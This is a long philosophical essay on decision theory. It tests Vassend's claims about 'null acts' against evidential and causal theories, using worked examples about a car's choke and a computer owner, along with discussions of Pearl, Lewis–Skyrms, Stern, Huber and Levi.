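To correct for the confounder, she works out the chance of starting separately for cold and warm days and gives each kind of day its ordinary weight of one half. The corrected chance is 0.6 if she leaves the choke alone, the same as her forecast, and 0.5 if she forces the rich mixture. So both claims are true of the corrected probabilities, although she forces the mixture on half of all days. This is possible because the corrected probabilities, like interventional ones, need not average to the forecast.

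This example does little to help the evidentialist. Both claims hold in it only because the numbers happen to balance and the engine's temperature influences the driver's choice. In Vassend's system, nothing influences both the act and the outcome, so averaging over the values of U gives 0.9 and 0.5 again.

### The step that fails

Line 2 of the proof multiplies a strict inequality by Q(Aᵢ), which may be zero. Multiplying 0.5 < 0.9 by zero gives 0 < 0, which is false. If at least one interfering act has positive weight, the totals in line 3 still differ and the rest of the proof works. But if Q gives all its weight to the null act, the contradiction does not arise.

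Vassend's assumptions allow such a Q. Let the driver's forecast be 0.9, and let Q give probability 1 to leaving the choke alone. Claim 1 is true, since 0.9 = 0.9, and Claim 2 is true, since 0.5 < 0.9. Extendability also holds, because the weighted average is 1 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.5 = 0.9. The two claims put her forecast at the top of the permitted range, which runs from 0.5 up to and including 0.9.

The table shows what happens as the driver becomes more confident that she will leave the choke alone.

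| Act credence for leaving the choke alone | Forecast | Probability of starting if she leaves it alone | Amount by which Claim 1 fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.08 |
| 0.99 | 0.896 | 0.90 | 0.004 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |

Claim 2 holds in every row. The last column is the probability that she will interfere multiplied by 0.4, which is how much interfering would reduce her chance of starting the car. In general, Extendability implies that

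Vₙ − V = Σ Q(Aᵢ) × (Vₙ − Vᵢ),

where the sum runs over the interfering acts. Claim 1 makes the left-hand side zero. The two claims together make each Vₙ − Vᵢ on the right positive, so every Q(Aᵢ) must be zero. The corrected result is therefore that Claim 1, Claim 2 and Extendability are consistent, but jointly force Q to give the null act probability 1. If an agent has act credences, she must be certain that she won't interfere. If she has none, her other beliefs must be ones that only such certainty would fit.

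This case can arise because Vassend treats conditional probabilities as primitive. Under the ratio formula, an agent who gives probability zero to forcing the choke has no probability for starting the car given that she forces it, so Claim 2 is undefined for her. If Claim 2 is defined for an agent under this formula, she gives every interfering act positive probability, and the original proof is valid with her act credences as Q.

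The two claims can still hold together if an agent is certain what she will do, but the result is odd. Suppose a second student is 90% confident of passing if she studies, 20% confident if she doesn't, and 90% confident overall. These figures satisfy extendability only if Q gives studying probability 1, so she seems to be taking it for granted that she will study. Her probability of passing given that she studies then equals her overall forecast. By the evidential version of Claim 1, studying therefore has no influence on whether she passes, even though she is 70 percentage points more confident of passing if she studies than if she doesn't.

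This happens with any act the agent is certain she will perform, since conditioning on something with probability 1 changes nothing. If the owner of the computer were certain that she was about to open it and pull out some wires, the evidential version of Claim 1 would be true of pulling out the wires. So if a person is certain that she will go to the cinema, the equation is true because of her certainty, and it would be true even if going to the cinema affected the computer.

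The owner is supposed to use the two claims to decide what to do, but if she can accept both only when she is already certain of going to the cinema, they can't help her while she is undecided. Vassend could recover his original conclusion by requiring a Q that gives positive probability to every act the agent is seriously considering. This seems reasonable for someone who is still wondering whether to open the computer.

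An agent can be certain of what she will do simply because she is perfectly rational. Pruss (2026) describes such an agent, who will get $5 if a coin lands heads and $1 if it lands tails. Heads has probability 1/2 if she chooses option F and 1/4 if she chooses option L, so F is worth $3 and L is worth $2, and she is certain to choose F. But then L has probability zero, the ratio formula gives no probability for heads given L, and she can no longer compare the two options. Pruss thinks causal decision theorists face the same problem. One remedy he mentions is Popper functions, which take conditional probabilities as basic and so let an agent condition on events of probability zero. Conditional probabilities of this kind also let an agent who is certain not to interfere accept both of Vassend's claims.

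### The same result as a fact about preference

This way out isn't available in a standard formal version of evidential decision theory. Richard Jeffrey presented the theory in 1965, and *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability* (Bolker, 1967) stated conditions under which numerical utilities and probabilities can represent an agent's preferences. In Jeffrey's theory, acts, states and outcomes are all propositions, and the agent has preferences about which propositions are true. "I force the rich mixture" is a proposition of the same kind as "the engine is cold". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* entry (2015), the agent seems to assess her own options from a third-person perspective.

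How desirable a proposition is depends on the different ways in which it could be true and on how likely each of them is. If A and B can't both be true, the desirability of "A or B" is

[P(A) × Des(A) + P(B) × Des(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

The corresponding condition on preferences is the averaging axiom. If an agent prefers A to B, she must rank "A or B" strictly between them. If she is indifferent between A and B, she must rank "A or B" equal to both. The forum post *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* illustrates this with two museums in Los Angeles. Someone who would rather visit the Museum of Jurassic Technology than the Getty should rank "one or the other" between them.

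To state Vassend's claims in this theory, one also needs the tautology, T, a proposition that is true in every possible world. Its desirability is the average over everything the agent thinks might happen, which is the expected utility V that she gets from her forecast. For the driver, who is certain to perform exactly one of the three acts, T is equivalent to "A₁ or A₂ or A₃". Claim 1 becomes the claim that she ranks the null act level with T, and Claim 2 becomes the claim that she ranks T above both A₁ and A₂. The averaging axiom rules this out:

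1. "A₁ or A₂", the proposition that she interferes, can't rank above the better of A₁ and A₂. So T ranks above it.
2. The null act is level with T, so the null act also ranks above "A₁ or A₂".
3. By the averaging axiom, the null act therefore ranks strictly above "A₁ or A₂ or A₃".
4. But this last proposition is T, so the null act ranks above T and isn't level with it.

The argument uses no numbers or particular act credences. It shows that if an agent prefers leaving the system alone to interfering with it, she must regard learning that she will leave it alone as good news.

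Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, uses the convenient convention that T has a desirability of zero. For a driver who is 80% confident of leaving the choke alone, this means subtracting her forecast of 0.82 from every value. Leaving the choke alone then has a desirability of 0.08, forcing it either way has −0.32, and the average is 0.8 × 0.08 + 0.2 × (−0.32) = 0. Claim 1 failed by the same 0.08 in the table. The size of this difference can vary, because in this theory the same preferences can fit more than one set of probabilities and utilities, but every such set puts the null act above T.

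### Acts with probability zero

The ranking argument assumes that A₁ and A₂ are in the agent's preference ordering. Broome explains why acts of probability zero are not in it. Suppose the driver gave forcing the choke a probability of zero but still ranked it below leaving the choke alone. By the formula for desirability, "I leave the choke alone or I force it" would be as desirable as leaving it alone, since forcing it would have no weight. But the averaging axiom requires the disjunction to be strictly less desirable than leaving the choke alone. So the theory can't rank any proposition with probability zero without violating the averaging axiom, unless the agent is indifferent among all propositions.

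According to Broome, Bolker's response is that one can leave out the propositions to which a person gives probability zero. Broome thinks this may be acceptable for one person. It is more demanding in his own work on social preferences, where everyone has preferences over the same set of propositions and so must agree about which ones have probability zero. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* calls the restriction "austerity" and treats it as a virtue, on the grounds that an agent shouldn't have to rank things she is sure can't happen.

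When zero-probability acts are left out, certainty no longer makes the two claims compatible. If the driver gives some probability to setting the choke by hand, the averaging axiom prevents her from ranking the null act equal to T and the interfering acts below it. If she gives it no probability, the null act is equivalent to T, and Claim 1 is trivially true. But her preferences then no longer include A₁ and A₂, so she can't hold Claim 2 about them. Primitive conditional probabilities would let her keep the 0.5 for an act she is certain not to perform, but the Bolker–Jeffrey theory cannot represent that number.

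An evidentialist who relies on this theory thus has a tidy version of Vassend's result, but she also faces the puzzle about perfectly rational agents. A driver who is certain to leave the choke alone cannot rank doing so above forcing it, though that ranking might have seemed to be her reason for leaving it alone. Pruss (2026), in *Good's Theorem, perfect rationality, and conditioning on zero probability events*, considers the reply that real people always have some chance of making a mistake, so no act open to them has a probability of exactly zero, but he isn't entirely satisfied with it. If the driver allows a one in a thousand chance that she will fiddle with the choke after all, she can compare the acts again, and Claim 1 is false by 0.0004.

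## How causal theories represent not intervening

A causal decision theorist can accept both claims while she is still undecided. Vassend gets this result by leaving the agent out of the causal graph. The graph for the choke has nodes for the engine's temperature, the mixture and whether the car starts, but none for what the driver does. Her acts are operations that she performs on the graph from outside. Forcing the mixture either way yields a new probability distribution. Leaving the choke alone erases no arrows and sets no variables, so it yields the distribution she started with. Vassend counts this as an operation too, since one can always choose not to intervene on a graph. Write do(∅) for this empty intervention. The claims become:

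**Claim 1 (CDT):** P(E₁ | do(∅)) = P(E₁)

**Claim 2 (CDT):** P(E₁ | do(X₁)) < P(E₁) and P(E₁ | do(X₂)) < P(E₁)

For the driver, Claim 1 becomes 0.9 = 0.9, and Claim 2 becomes 0.5 < 0.9 in both instances. How likely she is to touch the choke doesn't matter, because P describes only the car, not her acts.

Claim 1 is now true by definition, but only of the empty intervention. The owner of the computer also has to believe that going to the cinema is an empty intervention on her computer, and she cannot learn that from a definition. If she shuts the machine in a hot cupboard before she leaves, she affects how it runs even though she never opens it. Whether an act is empty also depends on what the graph includes. Closing the curtains is an empty intervention on a graph of the computer's internal parts, but not on a larger graph that includes the temperature of the room. The substantive part of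 Claim 1 is therefore a causal judgement about a particular act, which the agent must make before the formalism can represent that act.

### Doing nothing is not forcing one value or the other

If the driver leaves the choke alone, the mixture will be either rich or lean. But leaving it alone differs from the disjunctive intervention do(X₁ or X₂), because her chance of starting the car is 0.9 if she forces neither value and 0.5 if she forces either one.

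In *Physical and Metaphysical Counterfactuals*, Judea Pearl, who developed the do-operator, explains why it doesn't apply to disjunctions. An intervention replaces the equation that normally determines a variable with a new one, such as X = x₁. "X is x₁ or x₂" can't serve as the new equation because it doesn't determine a value for X. One has to add a policy that gives the probability of each value, and the original model may contain no information about that policy.

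In Pearl's example, a town has three restaurants. Left to themselves, taxi drivers take visitors to restaurant 1 with probability 0.8 and to restaurants 2 and 3 with probability 0.1 each. After a terrible meal at restaurant 1, a visitor wishes she had asked for either of the others. Suppose that restaurant 3 pays 10% of the drivers to take everyone there, while the rest go to restaurant 1 eight times out of nine and otherwise to restaurant 2. If she had ruled out restaurant 1 and each driver had kept to their remaining preferences, she would have ended up at restaurant 2 with probability 0.9, not the 0.5 she might expect from the equal overall probabilities of restaurants 2 and 3. She couldn't have worked this out from the overall probabilities alone, but they are all she needs if she plans to get in and say nothing, which is the null act in this example.

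Some philosophers would define disjunctive interventions by imaging, a method due to David Lewis. Imaging moves the probability of each possibility that an act rules out to the most similar possibilities that remain. Pearl shows that, with a suitable measure of similarity, this is equivalent to a policy of observing the variable's usual causes and then choosing among the permitted values in their usual proportions. In the choke example, "rich or lean" rules nothing out, so no probability moves and the car starts with probability 0.9. This is the correct probability for leaving the choke alone, but the equivalent policy is a different act. Under that policy, the driver would read the engine's temperature and set a rich mixture on 90% of cold starts and 10% of warm ones. She can't do this, because she can't tell whether the engine is cold.

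In the imaginary debate that ends Pearl's paper, the opponent of imaging suggests that the value of a disjunctive intervention must at least lie between the values of its two disjuncts. In the choke example, both disjuncts have the value 0.5, so the disjunction would also have to have the value 0.5, but a policy that responds to the temperature can reach 0.9. The suggestion does hold for policies that ignore the outcome's other causes. Rosella and Sprenger (2023), in *Causal Modeling Semantics for Counterfactuals with Disjunctive Antecedents*, propose instead to average over the models that make the disjunction true. For the choke, these are the models in which the mixture is forced to be rich or forced to be lean, so the average is 0.5 however one weights them. On this account, too, "force X₁ or X₂" differs from doing nothing.

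### An act variable with an idle setting

An act variable, like the one Vassend adds to the graph with an arrow into X, can also represent the null act. *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* (Heckerman and Shachter 1995) describes a version that Pearl had introduced two years earlier. Pearl gave every variable in the graph a companion variable, with one value for each value that the original variable can be forced to take and another, "idle", for doing nothing.

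Heckerman and Shachter objected that Pearl treats intervention as a basic notion, although one needs causal knowledge to recognise an intervention. Suppose somebody gives a man a large sum of money to find out whether wealth makes him happy, and the man knows the money is stolen. If he doesn't care where it came from, the gift is an intervention on his wealth. If, like most people, he does care, the gift also affects his happiness directly, and the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of wealth. Recognising idleness takes causal knowledge too. A doctor who decides not to treat a patient, and tells him so, may reassure or alarm him. If this affects his recovery, her decision wasn't idle in the relevant sense.

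They define influence by asking what would happen under each act in each possible state of the world. A variable is "unresponsive" to a decision if, in every state, it would be the same whatever the agent did. Someone who bets on a fair coin has a 50% chance of winning whether she calls heads or tails, but whether she wins is responsive to her call. Similarly, the driver has a 50% chance of starting the car under either forced setting, although in any given state one setting would start the car and the other wouldn't. So an act can make a difference to an outcome even if the outcome is equally probable under every act. Vassend's null act does more than satisfy the equation in Claim 1, since it preserves the causal relationships in the system as well as the probability of E.

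Dawid (2021), in *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, uses a variable of the same kind, which he calls a regime indicator. For a medical treatment, it equals 1 if someone administers the treatment, 0 if someone administers the control, and ∅ if the choice is left to some outside source. The indicator has no probability distribution, because the decision-maker chooses its value, but one may still condition on it. Dawid regards this as a way to do causal inference with ordinary statistical tools and without the do-operator.

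His approach makes it easy to see what the driver must assume to get from her experience of an undisturbed choke to the probabilities for forcing it. She needs two assumptions:

- The engine's temperature has the same distribution whether or not anyone touches the choke.
- Given the temperature and the mixture, the car's chance of starting doesn't depend on whether the choke or a person set the mixture.

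The car's chance of starting depends on how the mixture came about as well as on the mixture itself, since finding the mixture rich and forcing it to be rich give different chances. Dawid mostly wants to know when data from the undisturbed regime can help someone choose between the two interventions, but the driver can also choose the undisturbed regime itself.

### One table and two distributions

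The next table gives the probability distribution for the choke under each setting of the act variable. The last row is the average of the other rows, weighted by a driver's credences of 0.8 that she will leave the choke alone and 0.1 that she will force it each way.

| | Cold, rich (starts) | Cold, lean | Warm, rich | Warm, lean (starts) | Chance of starting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave alone | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
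| Force rich | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Force lean | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| *Average* | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.41 | 0.82 |

The first three rows list ordinary conditional probabilities given the act. Operating on the original graph gives the same probabilities for starting the car and for every combination of temperature and mixture.

Vassend calls the distribution for this extended graph Q, and he keeps the name P for the original one. P represents the agent's beliefs about the system when she considers it apart from anything she might do. Q represents her beliefs about the system when she considers herself as part of it, and he describes it as "entangled" with her acts. With both distributions available, one can state both claims using only conditional probabilities:

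**Claim 1:** Q(E₁ | A₃) = P(E₁), or 0.9 = 0.9

**Claim 2:** Q(E₁ | A₁) < P(E₁) and Q(E₁ | A₂) < P(E₁), or 0.5 < 0.9 in both cases

Vassend accepts that a version of EDT with two distributions, P and Q, could succeed. But he finds it hard to see why an evidentialist would want the second distribution, since the natural way to explain the difference between P and Q is causal, with P describing the system before any intervention.

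In the table, P is the first row, and the driver's forecast comes from the last. Claim 1 is true if she compares the null act with the first row and false by 0.08 if she compares it with the last. She can recover P by conditioning Q on the null act, so all the numbers in P are already in Q. She also needs to believe that the first row shows how the car behaves when nobody disturbs it.

### The older version of causal decision theory

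Vassend concludes that his example favours CDT in general and its interventionist version in particular. He doesn't work through the example using the older version associated with David Lewis and Brian Skyrms, and that calculation doesn't support his conclusion about CDT in general.

The Lewis–Skyrms version involves no operations on graphs. Instead, the agent divides her credence among dependency hypotheses, each of which specifies how the outcome depends on what she does. She works out the expected utility of an act under each hypothesis and then averages the results, using her credences in the hypotheses as weights:

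EU(A) = Σ Cr(K) × Σ Cr(O | A & K) × U(O)

Here Cr is her credence function, the first sum runs over the dependency hypotheses K, and the second runs over the outcomes O. The driver has four hypotheses to consider:

| Dependency hypothesis | Credence | Leave alone | Force rich | Force lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold engine, choke would set rich | 0.45 | Starts | Starts | Fails |
| Cold engine, choke would set lean | 0.05 | Fails | Starts | Fails |
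| Warm engine, choke would set lean | 0.45 | Starts | Fails | Starts |
| Warm engine, choke would set rich | 0.05 | Fails | Fails | Starts |

The credences in the columns where the car starts add up to 0.9 for leaving the choke alone and 0.5 for forcing it either way, so the theory correctly recommends leaving it alone.

In this theory, though, the driver's acts are propositions like any others, so she may have credences in them. Suppose these are again 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Nothing about the engine or the choke affects what she will do, so her credence that the car will start is again 0.82. The causal value of the null act is 0.9, so Claim 1 fails by 0.08, as it does for an evidentialist.

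Vassend's whole proof also works with causal probabilities when the agent's acts are no evidence about which dependency hypothesis is true. The causal probabilities of an outcome then average to her forecast, just as the conditional ones do. So the outcome's causal probability can't equal the forecast under the null act and be lower under every alternative with positive credence. In Newcomb's problem the causal probabilities need not average to the forecast, because taking one box is evidence about what the predictor has done. But Vassend deliberately chose an example in which the acts provide no such evidence.

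The same thing happens to an interventionist who adds the act variable to her graph and gives it probabilities. But Dawid's regime indicator has no probabilities, so he can fill in the first three rows of the earlier table but has no weights to calculate the last, and so there is no forecast for the null act to exceed. One can still compare the null act with the undisturbed regime, but the first row represents both.

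Whether Claim 1 holds therefore depends on whether the probability distribution that supplies P(E) includes the agent's acts. It excludes them in Vassend's version of CDT but includes them in the Lewis–Skyrms version when the agent has act credences. Vassend notes that most philosophers regard the various versions of CDT as equivalent. These two versions recommend the same act in this example, but they differ on one of the two premises meant to explain the recommendation.

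A follower of Lewis can still express what the computer's owner believes by saying that, under every dependency hypothesis, the machine will do the same thing if the owner goes to the cinema as it would do by itself. This is a legitimate causal statement, and it doesn't mention the owner's forecast. So the older theory can represent the idleness of the null act, but only in the content of the hypotheses, not through Vassend's equation.

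### Whether every choice is an intervention

Vassend suggests that interventionists overlooked his kind of example because many of them think of decisions as interventions and so forget that an agent can also decide not to intervene. He adds that the usual Newcomb-style puzzles don't show this difference, because every act in them changes the graph in the same way. In Cheryl's case, for example, forcing herself to eat a banana and forcing herself to abstain both erase the arrow from her potassium deficiency.

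The idea that choices are interventions became prominent with Glymour and Meek's *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), although Vassend exempts them from his criticism. They argued that the two camps in decision theory have misdescribed their dispute. Both can use the evidentialist's formula, but they condition on different events. An evidentialist conditions on the event that she takes one box, while a causalist conditions on an action that brings this event about. In a causal graph, this action is an outside cause of the choice. The causal Markov condition, the standard assumption about these graphs, implies that such a cause is independent of everything it doesn't influence. So intervening to take one box is no evidence about the predictor's earlier prediction, and the agent should take both boxes.

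"Not intervening" means something different in the debate over Newcomb's problem than in Vassend's example. That debate is about whether the agent's choice is independent of the other causes in the graph. The driver with the choke may choose independently of everything else and still choose to leave the mixture to its usual causes. In the extended graph, she then intervenes on her own act, by setting it to idle, but not on the mixture. Nothing in the example influences her act, so conditioning on "idle" and intervening to make it idle both give 0.9.

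Stern (2016), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs*, argues that agents aren't always right to regard their choices as independent in this way. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem is right in every possible case, not merely in the cases so far. Then no outside cause can make the agent's choice differ from the prediction, so she can't intervene on her choice. Stern thinks she still has a decision to make, because she doesn't yet know what she will do, and that she should take one box. He says the same about a predictor who is right 95% of the time, if the errors are pure chance that no further cause explains.

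In other cases, the agent can be confident that she is intervening. Stern imagines Moriah, who wants yellowish skin for a zombie costume. Iron deficiency causes both yellowish skin and fatigue, but it does not influence her Halloween plans, so colouring her skin gives her no evidence that she will be tired.

An agent who isn't sure whether she is intervening might calculate the expected utility of each act both ways, and weight the two results by her confidence that she is intervening. Under this hybrid rule, an agent facing Newcomb's problem with a 95% reliable predictor should take one box unless she is more than about 99.9% confident that she is intervening. Stern rejects the rule because an agent can fail to intervene in more than one way. Suppose that an obsession with Halloween makes children colour their skin and also gets them ostracised at school. Moriah suspects that her plan might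 come from such an obsession, so she can't be sure that she is intervening. Under the hybrid rule, she would give some weight to everything bad that is associated with yellowish skin, including fatigue. But she knows that her plan doesn't come from iron deficiency, so she should ignore the fatigue and worry only about being ostracised.

Stern's solution, in *Decision and Intervention* (Stern, 2019), is to put the agent's intention in the graph, with arrows from whatever might influence it, and to evaluate the intention under each causal hypothesis she takes seriously. An agent considering doing nothing likewise needs to know whether any cause of her inaction also influences the outcome she cares about, not just that her inaction might have causes.

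### Uncertainty about the causal facts

In *Conditioning, intervening, and decision*, Hitchcock (2015) extended Glymour and Meek's proposal to cases involving crystal balls and time travellers. Stern's *The Chances of Choices* gives an example of the trouble such cases cause. An oracle tells a pregnant woman that her baby will be underweight. Underweight babies do better if the cause is their mother's smoking than if it is a genetic condition. If the woman takes up smoking, a genetic condition becomes less likely because there is another explanation for the low weight. Smoking can't change the baby's genes, yet conditioning on an intervention to smoke gives her the same good news as conditioning on smoking.

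The proposal also has problems without an oracle. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz raises three objections in his blog post *Intervenionist decision theory without interventions*. Two of them appeared in the first section. Random muscle movements can count as interventions although the agent doesn't control them, and an agent whose character fully determines her choice can't intervene on it. The second objection can apply even when the predictor in Newcomb's problem is fallible, because the predictor's mistakes may come only from poor evidence about the agent's character.

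Schwarz's remaining objection, which he credits to Stern, applies even when interventions are available. Let I be an intervention and O an outcome that it doesn't influence. The agent is equally confident in two hypotheses about their objective chances. On hypothesis H₁, I and O each have a chance of 0.9, and on H₂ each has a chance of 0.1. On both hypotheses they are independent. Before she acts, her credence in O is

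0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5.

But I is much more likely on H₁, so if she conditions on I, her credence in H₁ rises to 0.9, and her credence in O becomes

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

(The driver's forecast was also 0.82 by coincidence.) She is certain that I has no influence on O, yet conditioning on I raises her credence in O by 0.32. If she wants O, the formula will give her a reason to perform the intervention merely because it is good news.

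Stern's own remedy was to hold the agent's credences in the causal hypotheses fixed. She conditions on do(A) within each hypothesis and then averages the results using her original credences as weights, which brings the answer back to 0.5. Schwarz argues that this makes the do-operator redundant. In Newcomb's problem, for example, the million is certainly in the box under one hypothesis and certainly not under another. Taking both boxes is better by £1,000 under each, whether the agent conditions on the act itself or on an intervention to perform it. Without the do-operator, the theory is essentially the Lewis–Skyrms theory, with causal models as the dependency hypotheses.

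The 0.82 objection doesn't apply to Vassend's version, because he insists that do(A) isn't an event and that one can't condition on it. The empty intervention leaves the agent's credence in O at 0.5. But if Schwarz is right that causal decision theorists should give up interventions and return to the Lewis–Skyrms theory, they will lose the formal device that made Claim 1 true. They could get it back only by keeping act credences out of the theory.

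In *The Chances of Choices*, Stern tries to defend Glymour and Meek by restricting what counts as a genuine choice. He suggests that when an agent really has a choice, each option has the same objective chance until she decides. If so, both hypotheses in Schwarz's example must give I the same chance. Conditioning on I then doesn't change her credence in either hypothesis, and her credence in O stays at 0.5. Stern argues that a constraint like this would also handle the exotic cases, but he doesn't commit to it.

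Claim 1 would still be false after this rescue. A driver with three options would have a one in three chance of leaving the choke alone. If she matched her credences to these chances, her forecast for starting the car would be 0.9/3 + 0.5/3 + 0.5/3, or about 0.63, and Claim 1 would fail by about 0.27. So the evidentialist's formula can yield the causalist's recommendations without letting us say, in Vassend's terms, that the null act makes no difference.

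### Intervening as conditioning on all the evidence

In *Intervening is Conditioning*, Franz Huber defends the opposite view to Vassend's about the do-operator. He starts from the principle that one should condition on one's total evidence. Someone who sets the choke to rich learns both that the mixture is rich and that she has made it rich. According to Huber, she should then condition on the rich mixture while holding fixed the background conditions, whatever they are.

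In the choke example, holding the engine's temperature fixed is enough. With a rich mixture, the probability of starting is 1 if the engine is cold and 0 if it is warm. Averaging these using the original probabilities of cold and warm, 0.5 each, gives the interventional probability of 0.5. Ordinary conditioning gives 0.9 because it also raises the probability that the engine is cold to 0.9. Huber concludes that at least one version of CDT is a kind of EDT that respects the principle of total evidence.

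Huber doesn't discuss null acts, but his method extends to them. If the driver sets nothing, she has no forced value to add to her evidence. The probability of starting is 0.9 for both cold and warm engines, so averaging over them gives the original 0.9. Claim 1 is then true, as long as the original distribution describes the car without her. On Huber's view, an evidentialist of a sort can therefore accept both claims.

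Vassend could reply that choosing the weights still takes causal reasoning, since the driver keeps the original ones only because she believes that moving the choke doesn't affect the engine's temperature. Huber's most general formula requires less than a full causal graph, but the driver must still sort the variables into those that the model explains and those that it takes as given. An evidentialist who wants to avoid causal notions altogether would have to explain how to sort the variables without them.

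## Evidentialist replies and how far they succeed

Nobody seems to have published a reply to Vassend's article. The objections he answers came largely from journal reviewers and other commentators, and evidentialists can also draw on an older debate about whether people can predict their own choices. His proof has a gap for an agent who is certain not to interfere, but evidentialists don't need to dispute the rest of it. They can say that Claim 1 is false, that it is meaningless for someone who is still deliberating, or that they can hold their theory without taking a position on it. Their best reply is to restate the computer owner's reasoning without using Claim 1.

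### Rejecting Claim 1

By Claim 1, the owner's confidence in her computer stays the same if she supposes that she will leave it alone. An evidentialist can reply that her confidence should go up, because her forecast allows for the possibility that she will meddle. Vassend calls this alternative premise Claim 1*:

**Claim 1\* (EDT):** P(E₁ | A₃) > P(E₁)

Claim 1* is consistent with Claim 2, and together they still imply that leaving the system alone is best. But Vassend thinks that accepting Claim 1* creates a problem elsewhere for the evidentialist. In his example, a computer malfunctions about once every three weeks, so its owner can reasonably be about 2/3 confident of a good week. If she is an interventionist, 2/3 is both her prior probability of a good week and her probability of one if she leaves the machine alone.

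He gives no figures for tampering. Suppose that it would reduce the chance of a good week to 1/3, and that the owner thinks it 25% likely that she will tamper. Her forecast is then

0.75 × 2/3 + 0.25 × 1/3 ≈ 0.58.

An evidentialist's computer has worked in 67% of weeks, but she is only 58% confident that it will work next week. Vassend argues that she can explain the difference in two ways. She can say that the computer will depart from its usual behaviour if nobody touches it, which is implausible. Or she can admit that she hasn't set her prior to match the observed frequency, although matching it seems natural.

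The obvious reply is that the owner observed this frequency while nobody was tampering with the computer. It is therefore evidence of how probable a good week is if she leaves the machine alone, and an evidentialist can set that conditional probability to 2/3. The frequency is a poor guide to a week in which she may tamper with the machine, and she thinks there is a one in four chance that she will do so next week.

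The lower forecast is better calibrated. Suppose the owner is equally tempted to tamper in each of 100 weeks and gives in 25 times. About 50 of the 75 untouched weeks go well, as do about 8 of the other 25, for a total of 58. If she had given every week a 67% chance of going well, she would have been overconfident. A housemate who knows the owner's habits and hopes to borrow the computer should also give it a 58% chance of working.

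Suppose that the owner has sometimes tampered with the machine in the past. Over 60 weeks, she left it alone in 45, of which 30 were good, and tampered in 15, of which 5 were good. The overall frequency of good weeks is 35/60, or about 0.58, which matches her forecast if her habits haven't changed. An interventionist who wants to know how the machine behaves by itself can't use this figure and must first pick out the 45 untouched weeks, just as an evidentialist does. In Vassend's example, the interventionist can use the raw frequency only because all the recorded weeks are untouched.

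Vassend also objects that an evidentialist with act credences must have opinions about her own acts before she can assign a prior to anything she might influence. He imagines an owner who isn't thinking about repairs and only wants a prior to update later on new evidence. But if she isn't thinking about repairs, she presumably considers tampering very unlikely. If she gives it a probability of 1%, her forecast is 0.663, which is hardly different from 2/3.

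She can also update the conditional probability directly. Suppose that, when nobody touches the computer, its fan rattles before 60% of bad weeks and 30% of good ones. If she hears a rattle, the probability of a good week given that she leaves the machine alone becomes

(2/3 × 0.3) / (2/3 × 0.3 + 1/3 × 0.6) = 0.5.

She didn't need an act credence to work this out.

Vassend is right that if an agent has a single probability distribution, her unconditional opinion about the computer can't be independent of her opinions about herself. But this follows from the probability calculus, and it is equally true of a follower of Lewis and Skyrms who has act credences. It would be a serious problem for EDT if EDT used that unconditional opinion to rank acts, but it uses only the conditional probabilities. The evidentialist does have to give up one natural way of saying that a trip to the cinema is idle,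 which is that supposing she goes leaves her confidence in the computer unchanged. She can still say that, on this supposition, her confidence rises to the level that the computer's past behaviour supports, since she no longer has to allow for her own meddling.

### Doing without act credences

The forecast of 0.58 depends on the owner's 25% credence that she will tamper. Some philosophers think she shouldn't have any such credence while she is deciding. In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, Rabinowicz distinguishes two versions of this view. The weak thesis is that a deliberating agent doesn't give any of her options a probability of zero or one, and the strong thesis is that she doesn't give them probabilities at all. The main defenders of the strong thesis, Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi, both connect credences with betting.

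Whether someone should accept a bet normally depends on the odds. If she is 50% confident of rain, she should pay up to £5 for a bet that returns £10 if it rains. Spohn argued in 1977 that bets on one's own acts are different. Suppose the computer's owner regards tampering as £4 worse than leaving the machine alone. Someone offers her a bet that costs £10 and returns £15 if she tampers. Her net gain would be £5, so she should take the bet and tamper. If the bet costs £4 and returns £6, her net gain would be £2, so she should refuse. The ratio of price to prize is 2/3 in both cases, so the odds don't determine whether she should accept. If a credence is the ratio at which someone is just willing to bet, she has no credence that she will tamper.

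Rabinowicz points out that this argument assumes the owner is certain to tamper once she has accepted the bet. He constructs a better version, in which the offer only makes her think she is more likely to tamper. Her willingness to bet still can't measure the credence she had before the offer. Rabinowicz accepts this result but concludes only that credences and betting rates can differ. Even the offer of a bet on an ordinary event can change someone's credence in that event, since she may suspect that the person offering the bet has inside information.

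Rabinowicz also describes an arrangement that could reveal an act credence without giving the agent a new motive. The owner agrees to the price and prize of a bet, but the other party decides whether she buys or sells it. If she has no idea which it will be, the agreement gives her no reason to tamper or to refrain. Under a cautious rule that judges each option by its worst expected result, she should agree only if the ratio of price to prize equals her credence. Rabinowicz admits that people are rarely so uncertain about what the other party will do, so the method isn't very practical.

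Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, argues that if act credences equalled betting rates, principles of rational choice would be vacuous. Suppose the owner prefers leaving the computer alone, and someone offers her a bet that returns £10 if she leaves it alone. She can make sure of winning by doing what she wanted to do anyway, so she would pay any price up to £10. Her betting rate is therefore 1, and she must be certain that she will leave the computer alone. But Levi also holds that an act isn't available to someone who is certain that she won't perform it. Tampering is then no longer an option for her, so a principle that forbids it excludes none of her options. In general, agents would have only rational options to choose from.

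Rabinowicz replies that someone may be willing to perform two acts together but not one of them alone. A motorist behind a slow vehicle may be happy to swerve and accelerate, but if she doubts that she will swerve, she shouldn't accelerate. Similarly, the owner may be willing to accept the bet and leave the computer alone, but unwilling to pay £10 for the bet if she might tamper after all. Levi answers that the owner controls the whole combination, so if she doubts that she will leave the computer alone, she is predicting what she will do rather than deliberating about it.

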